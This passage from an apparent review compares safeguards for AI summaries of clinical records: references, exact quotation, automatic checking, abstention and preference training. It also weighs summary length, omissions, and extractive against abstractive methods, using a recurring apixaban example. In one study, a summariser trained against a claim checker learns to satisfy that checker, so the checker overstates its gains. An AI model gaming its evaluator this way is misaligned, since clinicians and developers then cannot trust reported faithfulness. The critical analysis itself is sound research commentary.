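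The third step would help with the apixaban record by placing "started", "stopped" and "on apixaban" side by side with their dates. But a generative model does the extracting and isn't forced to copy word for word, so an error can enter at the second step. The references point to whole notes and are listed at the end.

Eight physicians each reviewed the same eight patients and answered 19 questions about each one, such as whether the patient had had a heart ultrasound in the past six months. They alternated between using the record alone and the record with the summary. Two members of the research team had worked out the correct answers beforehand with no time limit.

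| | With summary | Without summary | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 9.45 minutes | 10.30 minutes | 0.46 |
| Accuracy, by whether the physician had access to the summary | 86.7% | 88.1% | 0.42 |
| Accuracy, by whether the physician actually answered from the summary | 88.0% | 86.4% | 0.51 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The time saved was 51 seconds, much less than the gain from practice, as physicians averaged 12.50 minutes on their first patient and 8.57 on their last. With about 30 questionnaires in each group, the data are compatible with a saving of nearly three minutes or a loss of about one minute.

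The two accuracy rows give opposite results, and the paper's abstract reports only the one that favours the summary. Comparing by access is fairer, because the researchers decided which physicians had the summary for which patients. The other row compares questions that physicians chose to answer from the summary with questions for which they relied on the record. When physicians had the summary, they used it alone for 69.5% of the questions. If they got 88.0% of those right and 86.7% right overall, they got about 84% of the rest right, which suggests that they went to the record for the harder questions.

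Physicians who relied more on the summary finished faster, with a correlation of −0.62 between use and time. This does not prove the summary saved time, because physicians are more likely to rely on it for straightforward patients.

How much physicians relied on the summary depended on the question. They answered from the summary alone 82.7% of the time for heart procedures, valve disease and dry weight (the patient's weight without excess fluid), but 27.6% of the time for reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that physicians find it easier to accept something a summary lists than to trust that something it doesn't list is also missing from the record. If so, the physicians recognized that the summary might have left something out.

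All eight said they were likely to use such summaries, and seven expected to save time. They valued the references but wanted to see each source by hovering over its reference instead of scrolling to the end. Some apparently disregarded a whole summary after noticing a minor inaccuracy. The study did not count errors in the summaries or compare the summaries with versions without references or extraction, so it cannot show which part of the design helped.

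### Linking a sentence to its source

When a summary cites a whole note, the reader still has to find the right line. The click-to-inspect interface that Parambath and colleagues tested opens the note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. A small language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then compares the summary sentence with each sentence in its source note using cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. It links to the highest-scoring sentence and labels the match "verified" if the score is at least 0.70 and "unverified" otherwise.

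The label "verified" overstates what a similarity score measures. "The patient takes apixaban" and "The patient no longer takes apixaban" could easily score above 0.70 even though they contradict each other. Parambath and colleagues set the threshold by reviewing examples internally and did not validate it statistically.

The system gives each summary sentence one link and never combines several notes in a sentence. This keeps checking simple but limits how much the summary can condense. The accurate generative summary of the apixaban record combines the day 1, day 3 and day 5 notes in one sentence, which this system could not do. *Traceable Text* (2024) used finer links, from individual phrases in summaries of progress notes to related passages.

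Between November 2023 and January 2024, Parambath and colleagues had 46 participants, from medical students to senior doctors, use the interface on two synthetic charts for about half an hour. Participants gave it an average of 86.25 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question form scored from 0 to 100. Many said they wanted to check only statements that were important or surprising, and one click let them do so without losing their place. Hartman, one of the three authors, works for the vendor, Abstractive Health.

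The score measures only ease of use, since the researchers did not time the checks or test whether readers judged the evidence correctly. Readers who check only surprising statements would miss plausible errors, such as the invented claim that apixaban was restarted.

Some incorrect links come from the system's instructions. The rewriting prompt in *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025* told the model to condense a set of numbered sentences into at most 75 words. If the model dropped a sentence, it had to add that sentence's number to the citations of the last sentence it wrote. This presumably kept relevant evidence among the citations for the contest's scoring, but a clinician who followed the link would find a passage that the sentence does not use.

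### Exact quotation

Software can guarantee the wording of a quotation if the quoted text never passes through the model. Yeung proposed this for healthcare in *Deterministic Quoting*. The model chooses which passage to quote, a database lookup inserts the text, and the screen displays it in a different style from the model's words. Willison (2024) points out that the model may still pick a misleading passage or put invented details in the text around the quotation.

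Alternatively, the model writes out the quotation and software searches the notes for it. An exact search can fail because notes contain line breaks and odd spaces that the model tidies up when it quotes. The software in *EviGen* (2026), a system that writes explanations backed by quotations from clinical notes, therefore standardises characters that look the same but have different codes, turns every run of spaces and line breaks into a single space, and ignores capitals in both texts.

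Quotations with an ellipsis need a separate rule, because no continuous passage in the notes matches them. If the software checks each half separately, it can approve a quotation that misleads. For example, a model could quote "No further bleeding … on apixaban" from the day 5 note in the apixaban record. Both halves appear in the note in that order, but together they suggest that the patient is tolerating a drug she no longer takes.

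Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often a genuine quotation also supports the claim beside it. They asked 14 models 222 machine-written questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked the wording, allowing for formatting differences and ellipses. A language model then judged whether the quotation alone supported every detail of the claim.

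| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

The judge found at least partial support for 97.7% of Claude Opus 5's claims. When the researchers looked for better quotations in the guideline sections the model had used, the share with full support rose to 85.1%. The model had usually quoted too little. In the apixaban record, this would be like writing that doctors stopped the drug on day 3 because of a gastrointestinal bleed, but quoting only "Apixaban stopped". A reader would still have to open the note to check the date and the reason. Longer quotations would fix this but take longer to read.

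The study used guidelines, which have one current version, so it did not test quotations that are genuine but outdated, such as "on apixaban" from day 5.

### Checking the draft and revising it

Many systems from 2025 and 2026 automatically check a draft, then correct, hide or flag the statements that fail. They usually start by splitting the draft into atomic claims, as VeriFact does. VentureBeat's *Mayo Clinic secret weapon against AI hallucinations* describes a version at the Mayo Clinic where software matches each fact to the source documents and a second model scores the match.

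The checker can use fixed rules instead of a language model. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) use rules that compare numbers, dates, negations and logical implications in the summary with those in the record. They tested the rules on 3,786 statements from 104 summaries and report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. A rule that compares numbers is well suited to catching errors like the altered creatinine.

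Revision is risky when the checker is often wrong. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer questions and GPT-4.1 mini check the answers against the guidelines. They reviewed by hand all 606 claims that the checker rejected on its first pass. Only 44.7–50.6% were real hallucinations, so about half of the corrections would have changed claims that had no hallucination. The procedure still cut hallucinated content to roughly a tenth. Patient notes could be harder for such a checker because, unlike guidelines, they contradict themselves.

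*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) divides the work among five programs. One selects the most relevant sentences from the notes, one writes a draft, one looks for unsupported sentences, one rewrites those sentences, and a supervisor decides when to stop. The rewriting program works from the shortened notes, so it cannot restore a fact that the selection step removed. The paper does not make clear how the selection step scores sentences. The published formula averages attention weights that in a standard model add up to 1 for every word, so every sentence would get the same score. The software presumably calculates something else.

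The evidence for AgenticSum is thin. Twenty-three people, most of them without a medical degree, compared drafts with revisions for three cases in which the draft was known to contain hallucinations. They rated the severity of the hallucinations at about 3.7–4.1 out of 5 in the drafts and 1.9–2.1 in the revisions. Three such cases are weak evidence of how the system would perform on ordinary notes, where many drafts may have few errors to correct. Piya and Beheshti also state that the system does not address subtle omissions.

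### Withholding doubtful sentences

Another approach uses *attention*, the weight a language model gives to each word of its input as it produces each word of the summary. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, add up these weights for each source sentence. If the weights for a summary sentence are concentrated on particular source sentences, the software links to them and treats the summary sentence as well grounded. If the weights are spread thinly, it can withhold the sentence and ask a clinician to review it.

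They tested this on 3,265 doctor–patient dialogues and radiology reports, with Claude Opus 4.6 judging which statements the source fully supported. For a small model trained on medical data, withholding the least-grounded 20% of the output raised the fully supported share of the remainder from 61.7% to 72.6%. On average, for every 100 statements, this hides about 16 that are not fully supported and 4 that are, and leaves about 22 that are not fully supported. For a general-purpose model, the fully supported share rose only from 62.2% to about 64–65%.

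The method may therefore work poorly with the general-purpose models that most hospitals use. Attention also shows only where a model's words came from, so a sentence copied from an outdated line would probably score well.

### Training on a checker's preferences

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, used a checker to train the summariser to make fewer errors in the first place. Their method is supported by stronger evidence than the other revision methods described here. They prepared 30 sets of notes for each of 72 patients from MIMIC-III, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote eight hospital-course summaries for each set. A second model labelled every claim as supported by the notes, contradicted by them or not addressed in them. They then trained Llama to prefer the better of two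 summaries of the same set of notes.

The checker was unreliable on individual claims, as only about 29% of its confident warnings on the development data were correct. The pairs were still useful because they compared total apparent contradictions, which averaged 0.5 in the better summary and 4.8 in the worse.

A summary can also look more faithful by saying less. The researchers therefore rejected pairs whose summaries differed by more than six claims, and gave credit for covering more content. Without these controls, the "better" summaries averaged 1.6 fewer claims than the worse ones, and the trained model repeated itself about five times as often.

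They tested the result with the checker used in training and with GPT-4o as a separate judge. The table gives the share of claims that the judge labeled as contradicted by the notes.

| Patients and judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 other MIMIC-III patients, training checker | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| 20 other MIMIC-III patients, GPT-4o | 11.6% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients, training checker | 1.94% | 0.93% |
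| 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients, GPT-4o | 11.17% | 10.22% |

The first row overstates the improvement, since the model had learned to satisfy that checker. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the improvement on the 20 patients was smaller but substantial. Two researchers, who were specialists in medical text but not practising clinicians, compared summaries without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the trained model for faithfulness in 56 of 100 comparisons and the original in 18.

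The gain was much smaller on the 1,000 newer patients, for whom the researchers fixed every setting in advance. By GPT-4o's assessment, the share of summaries with at least one contradicted claim fell only from 58.5% to 54.4%. The trained model made as many claims per summary as before, so fewer claims do not explain the drop. Both databases come from the same Boston hospital, and performance elsewhere could differ again.

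### What each safeguard guarantees

| Safeguard | Is the quotation genuine? | Does it support the statement? | Is anything important missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software inserts the quotation or checks it for an exact match | Guaranteed | Not checked | Not checked |
| Link to the most similar sentence | Guaranteed, as the link opens the note itself | Likely but not guaranteed | Not checked |
| Automatic checking and revision | Depends on the system | More likely, but checkers make mistakes | Not checked, and revision may delete true statements |
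| Withholding weakly grounded sentences | Not checked | More likely for what remains | Made worse, as some true statements disappear |
| Template of required items | Not checked | Not checked | Checked only for items in the template |
| Access to the extract behind the summary | Guaranteed if software copied the extract | The reader can judge | Shows what rewriting dropped, but not what extraction missed |

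Only the template and the extract help with omissions. A template makes a gap visible because the item for bleeding is either filled in or blank. But it covers only the items its designers thought to include, and a template for heart failure might not include black stools. A blank can also mean that the notes record no bleeding or that the model failed to find it.

The old plan in the apixaban record would pass most of these safeguards. A system has to retrieve the day 3 note as well and compare the dates to catch it. Even then, the two entries look like a restart, so the safest output shows both and tells the clinician to check the drug chart.

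## What shorter summaries gain and leave out

Showing both apixaban entries and a reminder to check the drug chart makes a summary longer, and a clinician in a hurry may stop reading before reaching the reminder.

### Length and conciseness

The usual measure of shortening is the *compression ratio*, the share of the source's words that the summary removes:

> Compression = 1 − (words in the summary / words in the source)

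Some authors instead divide the source's length by the summary's. A summary one-fifth as long as its source has a compression of 80% by the first definition and 5 by the second.

Neither figure measures conciseness, because a concise summary must also give readers the information they need. The four earlier summaries of the invented 47-word apixaban record are 60% to 68% shorter than the record, and the shortest is the extract that omits the bleed.

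How much a note can be shortened without losing facts also depends on how repetitive it is. Half of all words in the Penn Medicine notes were duplicates, so a program could in principle remove half of that text and lose almost no facts. Removing half of a terse note would lose a lot. *LLM Generated Clinical Histories* (Lyo, 2025) reports that a language model made the histories radiologists read before interpreting a scan over 93% shorter. Without knowing how repetitive the original records were, we can't tell how much information the radiologists lost.

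A summary can also be both too long and incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot in which GPT-4o wrote patient histories from PDF documents. Clinicians found the histories clear and relevant but wordy and repetitive, and 45% of the histories lacked thoroughness. The physicians who tested Epic's chart summariser in San Diego complained mostly about missing information, but 17 of their comments were about irrelevant material and six were about length. One summary written before a colonoscopy listed bunions and chicken pox. Another left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes mentioned it. Kahl and colleagues think the tool's single prompt may explain some of the omissions, since emergency physicians and family doctors need different things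 from the same chart.

### Why copied text stays long

An extractive program can meet any word limit by choosing fewer sentences. Its difficulty is that it fits fewer facts into the limit. Suppose the apixaban record also contained these two sentences, from different authors:

> Patient with new atrial fibrillation on apixaban has black stools.
>
> Patient with new atrial fibrillation had gastrointestinal bleed, apixaban stopped.

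Each sentence contains something the other lacks, so an extract needs both and takes 20 words. A rewriter can merge them into ten:

> New atrial fibrillation, apixaban stopped, gastrointestinal bleed with black stools.

Clinicians write most notes to make sense alone, so each note introduces the patient again, and an extract from several notes repeats the introduction. A rule against repetition, such as maximal marginal relevance, does not help here. If a sentence shares six of its ten words with an earlier one, the rule would penalise it heavily and might discard the only mention that doctors stopped a drug.

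Extracting smaller units brings in less unneeded text, as the Japanese experiments with clinical segments suggested, but it also loses context. Rewriting avoids this trade-off because it can drop part of a sentence and keep the rest grammatical, though it relies on the model to select the important part.

### Shorter discharge summaries in Groningen

Mehri and colleagues measured what shorter summaries gain and leave out by comparing generated discharge summaries with physicians' own at the University Medical Centre Groningen. In one week of April 2025 the hospital discharged 1,065 patients, of whom 300 had a finalised physician's summary. For each of these, Epic's tool for drafting hospital courses, running on GPT-4o, wrote a second summary from the notes, which no physician edited. The tool failed to generate six drafts and two cases were unsuitable, leaving 292 pairs from 16 departments.

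Epic keeps the prompt secret, but Mehri and colleagues describe it as telling the model to favour clinically relevant information from the stay, leave out routine details and avoid unsupported inferences. The summaries were therefore short partly because of these instructions. Two clinicians from a pool of eight scored both versions in each pair, reading them in random order without knowing which was which.

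| | Generated | Physicians' |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (range) | 124 words (68–176) | 204 words (40–966) |
| Median completeness, out of 5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Median correctness, out of 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median conciseness, out of 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Median total, out of 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Both reviewers would trust it | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Only one would | 11.6% | 4.5% |
| Neither would | 3.1% | 0% |

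The differences in completeness and conciseness were statistically significant, but those in correctness and total score were not. The researchers classed the two versions as equivalent in most pairs. The physician's version was more complete in 8.2% of pairs and the generated one in 3.4%. The generated version was more concise in 7.9% of pairs and the physician's in 2.7%.

Mehri and colleagues conclude from the equal totals that the two were of comparable quality. But in a total, a point for conciseness counts the same as a point for completeness, and few clinicians would accept that if the missing item were the treatment plan. Scores were also clustered near the maximum, so the scale could not separate good summaries from very good ones.

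The range of summary lengths may matter more than the average. Physicians' summaries ran from 40 to 966 words, presumably because some stays were more complicated than others, while the longest generated summary had 176 words. If the tool writes about the same amount for every patient, it leaves out the most detail for complicated stays, where the next doctor most needs it.

Twenty generated summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less for completeness. The researchers listed what each lacked:

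| Missing item | Summaries, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Clinical course | 10 |
| Management plan | 9 |
| Additional diagnostic tests | 7 |
| Diagnosis or working diagnosis | 5 |
| Treatment | 5 |
| Medication | 5 |
| Medical history | 4 |
| Follow-up or discharge advice | 2 |
| Physical examination | 1 |
| Laboratory results | 1 |

Some plans may be missing because the tool's task was to write the hospital course, not a whole discharge letter. That does not explain why ten summaries lacked the clinical course itself.

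Forty-three generated summaries and 13 by physicians each had at least one reviewer who did not trust them. Correctness scores were about equal, so omissions probably explain much of the gap. Mehri and colleagues offer another explanation, that reviewers may recognise a machine's style without being told the source. In the group's earlier work, clinicians could usually recognise it.

The reviewers did not have the patients' records. They judged completeness from clinical sense and by comparing the two versions, so they would seldom have marked either version down for a fact that both omitted. They reported no hallucinations, but they could notice only statements that were implausible or clashed with the other version. If one version of the apixaban case had reported a restart by day 5 and the other had not mentioned it, a reviewer without the notes could not have told whether the model had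 invented the restart or the physician had forgotten to include it. Mehri and colleagues reply that family doctors also read discharge summaries without the records. That makes the study a fair test of how a summary strikes its reader, but a weak test of faithfulness.

### The opposite result at the same hospital

Generated summaries were rated *less* concise than physicians' in an earlier Groningen study, *Quality and efficiency of integrating customised large language model-generated summaries* (Schoonbeek, Workum and colleagues, 2025). Forty-two physicians summarised 50 patient records, and a language model built into the record system summarised the same 50. Ten other physicians, who did not know the source, scored the generated summaries 3.0 out of 5 for conciseness and the physicians' 3.5. Completeness and correctness did not differ significantly, and 57% of the evaluators preferred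 the generated versions.

The two studies differed in several ways, including the prompt, the type of summary and the reviewers. Physicians in the earlier study wrote summaries for the experiment, while the later study used letters that physicians had written in routine care, which may contain pasted text. The reversal therefore can't be attributed to any one of these differences, but it does show that language models don't always write shorter summaries than physicians. A developer can make the same model terse or wordy by changing its instructions.

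### How much diagnostic information survives

Boll, Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DistillNote*, varied the length deliberately and measured what was lost. They took 64,734 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and kept only the sections that a doctor would know at admission, such as the history and the physical examination. They then had open language models from 2024 and 2025 shorten each note in three ways:

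1. A *one-step* summary came from a single request to summarise the note.
2. A *structured* summary came from four requests, covering the complaint, the medical history, the examination and the patient's social and family background. Each request allowed one sentence.
3. A *distilled* summary condensed the four sentences again.

Next, they trained three models to predict from the text whether a patient had heart failure. If a summary keeps the relevant signs, a model trained on summaries should predict nearly as well as one trained on full notes. The main score, AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with heart failure above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A second score, AUPRC, puts more weight on finding patients with heart failure without raising false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.22 on it, because 22% of the patients had heart failure.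 The table shows each score averaged over the three models.

| Text | Average words | Compression | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | – | 0.939 | 0.849 |
| One-step | 262 | 36% | 0.927 | 0.820 |
| Structured | 195 | 53% | 0.921 | 0.805 |
| Distilled | 87 | 79% | 0.900 | 0.783 |

Each cut in length reduced accuracy slightly. By Boll and colleagues' own word counts, the distilled summaries are 4.8 times shorter than the notes. Their abstract says "about 20 times smaller", which may be a slip for the roughly 20% of the text that remained. The abstract also says the summaries retain 97% of the performance, a figure that compares the best model on distilled summaries with the best on full notes. The loss looks larger when expressed as mistakes. The models ranked about 6 in 100 pairs of patients the wrong way round with full notes, and about 10 in 100 with distilled summaries.

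The results also depended on which model read the text. Phi-4, the smallest of the three, had the best AUROC on full notes (0.941) and the worst on distilled summaries (0.873), while DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 0.935 to 0.917. Phi-4 wrote the two longer kinds of summary and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the distilled ones, so some of the difference between summary types may come from the model that wrote them rather than their length.

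Heart failure is an easy test for a summary because it tends to leave evidence throughout a note, in the history, the swollen legs and the drug list. A summary can omit several of these signs and still reveal the diagnosis, but a fact recorded only once is lost if the summary leaves it out. The medical history prompt instructed the model to mention ongoing drugs only if they had recently changed, and allergies only if clinically relevant. The drug section of the notes averaged about 64 words, so leaving most of it out saved a good deal of space. If a patient who had taken apixaban for years arrived with a bleed, her structured and distilled summaries might not mention the drug.

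Two clinicians compared unlabelled pairs of summaries against the original notes, using 18 notes in all, and leaned towards the longer text. They preferred the one-step summary to the distilled one in 9 of 12 comparisons, both for relevance and for usefulness in making decisions. They also preferred it to the structured version in 8 of 12 comparisons for relevance and 7 of 12 for usefulness. With so few comparisons, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time even if the clinicians had no real preference. The clinicians described the distilled summaries as short and sufficient for clear cases.

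A language model that judged the same summaries rated the distilled ones best at avoiding fabrication, yet they did worst in the prediction test. A shorter summary contains fewer statements that can be wrong. A hospital that chooses its summariser on hallucination rates alone may therefore end up with the one that leaves out the most.

Better models can omit less without writing longer summaries, at least for a narrow task. AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows* describes a system that writes cancer histories for radiologists. The histories were 62% complete with GPT-4o mini (2024) and 95.5% complete with GPT-5-mini (2025), and accuracy was above 93% with both. A cancer history for radiologists is easier to define than a summary of the whole patient. In whole-patient summaries, the newer models in *Synthetic Hospital* still left out around half of the relevant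 findings.

### Whether brevity saves time

The Groningen summaries were 80 words shorter than the physicians', which saves 20 seconds at an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute. Any larger saving has to come from replacing chart reading. The median Wisconsin chart of 58,662 words would take about four hours to read at the same speed, but nobody reads it all. Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 million American encounters in which clinicians spent a little over five minutes on each chart. A summary can only save time from those five minutes of skimming, and a clinician who has to check it loses part of the saving.

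Measured savings in time and mental effort are small or uncertain. In the heart-failure experiment by Verma and colleagues, physicians who had a summary finished 51 seconds sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The breast surgery pilot did not clearly reduce clinicians' mental effort, partly because they had to correct errors in 40% of cases. Schoonbeek and colleagues found that physicians took seven minutes to write a summary and the model took 15.7 seconds, but that comparison leaves out the time a physician needs to check the draft. Mehri and colleagues planned to measure time in the later study, but the record system could not yet supply the figures.

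Clinicians' own estimates of time saved are higher and vary widely. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a tool that prepares patient summaries and suggests clinical trials for radiation oncologists. Survey respondents estimated that it saved them a combined total of about 560 minutes a day, though time saved did not always mean less time reviewing charts. Those who reported larger savings were also more satisfied, so enthusiasm for the tool may have influenced the estimates.

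In radiology, where doctors read a short history before each scan, the case for shorter summaries is plausible but mostly untested. Lyo left the effect on reading time and diagnostic accuracy to later studies. The projected gain from the cancer-history system was up to $70,942 a year in extra revenue per radiologist, assuming that radiologists read only cancer scans. The best model for that system also took 221 seconds per summary, so a hospital would have to prepare the summaries before the radiologist opened the case.

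In November 2026, *AI Chart Summaries Cut Radiologist Workloads* (Yesil, 2026) reported that chart summaries had reduced clinicians' evaluation time by 17% with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. In a five-minute chart review, that would save about 50 seconds. Yesil does not identify the study, the number of radiologists or the model, so the claim is worth following up but is not yet evidence. Yesil adds that clinicians must still check the details against the chart, and it is unclear whether the 17% accounts for that time.

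## Copied and rewritten summaries compared directly

Only two clinical studies appear to have shown clinicians both copied and rewritten text, and both are small. A few others, including the discharge-summary experiment by Shing and colleagues, used software to score both kinds. Researchers may have made few direct comparisons because they thought the answer was obvious. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (2025), for example, justifies extraction as faithful and traceable, and offers its system as a baseline for later abstractive work.

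### Evidence for a suspected diagnosis

A radiologist who suspects bleeding on an emergency brain scan may want to find supporting evidence in the patient's old notes. *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to find it.

Two were generative, using Flan-T5 XXL and Mistral-Instruct, open models from 2022 and 2023 that were small even then, because hospital policy did not allow patient notes to be sent to models hosted elsewhere. Each model read one note at a time and answered whether the patient was at risk of the suspected condition. The software asked why only if the model answered yes. A second pair of prompts asked whether the patient already had the condition and what the signs were. The researchers separated the questions because a single prompt produced too many false alarms. On 40 notes from patients without the condition,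 Flan-T5 correctly answered no only three times when one prompt asked for both the answer and the explanation. With separate prompts, both models answered no all 40 times.

The third method was extractive. GPT-3.5 listed risk factors for the diagnosis without seeing any patient data. ClinicalBERT, an older language model trained on clinical notes, converted the list and the sentences in the patient's notes into embeddings, and the method returned the 20 sentences whose embeddings were closest to the list's.

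Three radiologists from Brigham and Women's Hospital, with 8, 15 and 25 years of experience, judged the results on 16 cases, each pairing a patient with a diagnosis. Half the cases came from MIMIC-III and half from their own hospital. The radiologists checked whether each piece of evidence was in the note and, if so, how useful it was.

| Method | Useful evidence, MIMIC-III | Useful evidence, Brigham | Invented evidence |
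|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 47.7% | 59.0% | 4.9% |
| Flan-T5 | 41.5% | 48.4% | 9.4% |
| Extractive retriever | 34.4% | 39.7% | Not possible |

The radiologists found the generated evidence more precise and concise than the retrieved evidence. The retriever often returned a useful fact surrounded by irrelevant text, because clinical notes are so badly punctuated that software struggles to find where sentences end. In one example, it returned the patient's heart disease, strokes and aneurysms along with a flu vaccination, an amoxicillin allergy and several form headings. The generative model returned only the heart disease, strokes and aneurysms, copied word for word from the note.

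### Why the retriever may have lost

As the example suggests, the methods differed in how they searched as well as in how they worded the results, so the study cannot show how much of the gap came from rewriting. A language model that selects numbered sentences, like those in the ArchEHR-QA contest, would have been a stronger extractive baseline than ClinicalBERT.

The fixed list of 20 sentences also put the retriever at a disadvantage. If a record holds only five useful sentences, a program that must return 20 can't score above 25%, while a generative model can stop after five. The researchers dropped diagnoses with more than 20 pieces of evidence to save the radiologists time, but those are the cases where the fixed list would have lowered the retriever's score least.

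The percentages do not show how much useful evidence each method found. On the MIMIC-III cases, Mistral-Instruct produced 44 pieces of evidence, of which about 21 were useful. If the retriever returned its full 20 sentences for each of the eight cases, about 55 of its 160 sentences were useful. Some of those probably repeated one another, and a generated piece can combine several facts, so these counts do not establish which method found more. Under the same assumption, the radiologist had to read about 105 retrieved sentences that did not help.

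The radiologists preferred the retriever in three cases. In one, they were looking for evidence of demyelination, damage to the insulation around nerve fibres, which can look like a tumour on a scan. The retriever copied passages from a pathology report showing that the patient probably had a tumour instead. Extracts can help in this way because they can include useful text that nobody asked for. The generative method was poorly suited to finding evidence against the diagnosis because it was prompted only for reasons to believe it.

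Sixteen cases is a small sample, and the radiologists measured their agreement on only ten pieces of evidence from one patient (a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, of 0.68). Ahsan and colleagues therefore ran a larger test on 150 cases with Mistral-Instruct as the judge. It rated 55.0% of its own evidence useful on MIMIC-III and 59.8% on the Brigham records, compared with 29.7% and 28.7% of the retriever's. The larger test adds little, because the model was rating its own output and had agreed less with the radiologists on copied text than on generated text.

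### Using confidence to catch invented evidence

The invented evidence was plausible. For the patient with suspected demyelination, Flan-T5 generated "numbness and tingling in the arms and legs", a typical symptom that appeared nowhere in the notes. For another patient, Mistral-Instruct invented a history of the condition the radiologist suspected. Errors like these are dangerous because they confirm what the reader already thinks.

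The researchers scored each piece of evidence by combining the probabilities the model gave its tokens, adjusted for length. Invented evidence tended to score lower. The AUROC was above 0.9 for both models, meaning that a real piece of evidence outscored an invented one more than nine times in ten. Software could therefore hide low-scoring evidence or prompt the radiologist to check the note.

The result is based on only about 20 invented pieces, and the researchers did not set a cut-off and test it on new patients. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

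### Extracts replaced by written summaries

*Development of a digital tool to support overview in complex patient cases* (Emén, Broks and colleagues, 2026) reports the other comparison, which was made during the design of DigiTeam, a Norwegian prototype that gathers a patient's notes from the hospital, the family doctor and municipal care services. Between June 2023 and May 2024, 17 physicians each used one version of it to review the deidentified records of one of three real patients. The records ranged from about 300 to 3,050 pages.

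In the second version, the page for each health problem contained passages copied from the notes, a short status summary and the treatment plan. Most of the physicians who tried it overlooked these pages or did not use them. The researchers made the pages easier to find in the third version, but the physicians then complained that there was too much text. One wanted to know the patient's current condition before deciding what else to read. In the fourth version, the researchers replaced the copied passages with newly written summaries, which they report got a better response.

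One of the researchers, a physician, wrote most of the summaries by hand. The study therefore supports condensed text over copied text, but not software over either. It is also weak as a comparison:

- Three physicians saw the second version, five the third and three the fourth, and nobody saw copied and written summaries side by side.
- The first nine physicians, who would include everyone who saw the second version, had no structured introduction to the program. That could explain why they missed the pages.
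- The fourth version also added a new type of patient, with notes from municipal services.

The physicians' comments are more informative than the ranking. One hospital doctor valued the treatment plan most and said, "This is not found in the records, someone has to create it". Several physicians also asked who had written the summaries and when, even though the writer was a colleague. They liked the links to the original notes because they could check the text themselves.

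### Both methods on the same hospital records

In *Discharge Summary Hospital Course Summarisation of In Patient Electronic Health Record Text* (2022), Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues trained extractive and abstractive systems on 47,591 admissions from MIMIC-III and 1,586 stroke admissions at King's College Hospital in London. They used a version of ROUGE-L to score the output against the hospital courses that physicians had written.

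| System | MIMIC-III | King's College Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained extractor | 31.1 | 20.6 |
| BART, rewriting | 32.7 | 22.1 |
| BART, guided by a list of the patient's problems | 34.7 | 26.6 |
| Copied opening, then BART | 34.9 | 23.6 |
| Best extract possible with the answer in hand | 35.3 | 35.6 |

The extractors and BART scored nearly the same, but their scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers scored the extractors against up to the first 15 sentences of each physician's paragraph and BART against the whole paragraph. The last row shows a program that could consult the physician's paragraph while choosing sentences. It scored 35.6 on the London records, well above every real system. On those records, the extractors lost more by choosing the wrong sentences than by being unable to rewrite them.

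Two clinicians rated 40 of the MIMIC-III summaries, but none came from a purely extractive system. They rated 58% of the guided model's summaries as acceptably consistent with the notes, compared with 90% of the physicians' own. In one case, the physician had written that there was no documented hypoxia (low oxygen) at the hospital, but the generated summary described the patient as hypoxic on admission to intensive care. The summaries with a copied opening scored well on ROUGE but read less coherently than those written entirely by BART.

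### Adding copied sentences to a generated summary

Nagar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *uMedSum*, tested a hybrid. They first compared six ways of prompting language models to write summaries, such as having the model list the key elements first or including worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 did best among the four models they tried. They did not test a purely extractive system. The hybrid then edits the best summaries in two steps:

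1. An entailment model checks the summary sentence by sentence. If it is unsure about a sentence, the software splits it into atomic claims and checks those. It deletes whatever the source does not support.
2. The software picks two key sentences from the source. If the summary does not already cover one, it copies that sentence in at the point where it reads most naturally.

The researchers used 250 examples from each of three datasets: radiology reports from MIMIC-III, doctor-patient conversations, and patients' written questions. Only the radiology reports are clinical notes. Three of the researchers' scores compare the summary directly with its source. SummaC and an entailment score measure faithfulness. QuestEval is meant to reflect how much information the summary keeps. It generates questions automatically and checks whether the answers found in the summary match those in the source.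 The table gives the three scores in that order, each out of 1, for GPT-4 with the best prompting method.

| Version | Radiology reports | Conversations | Patients' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
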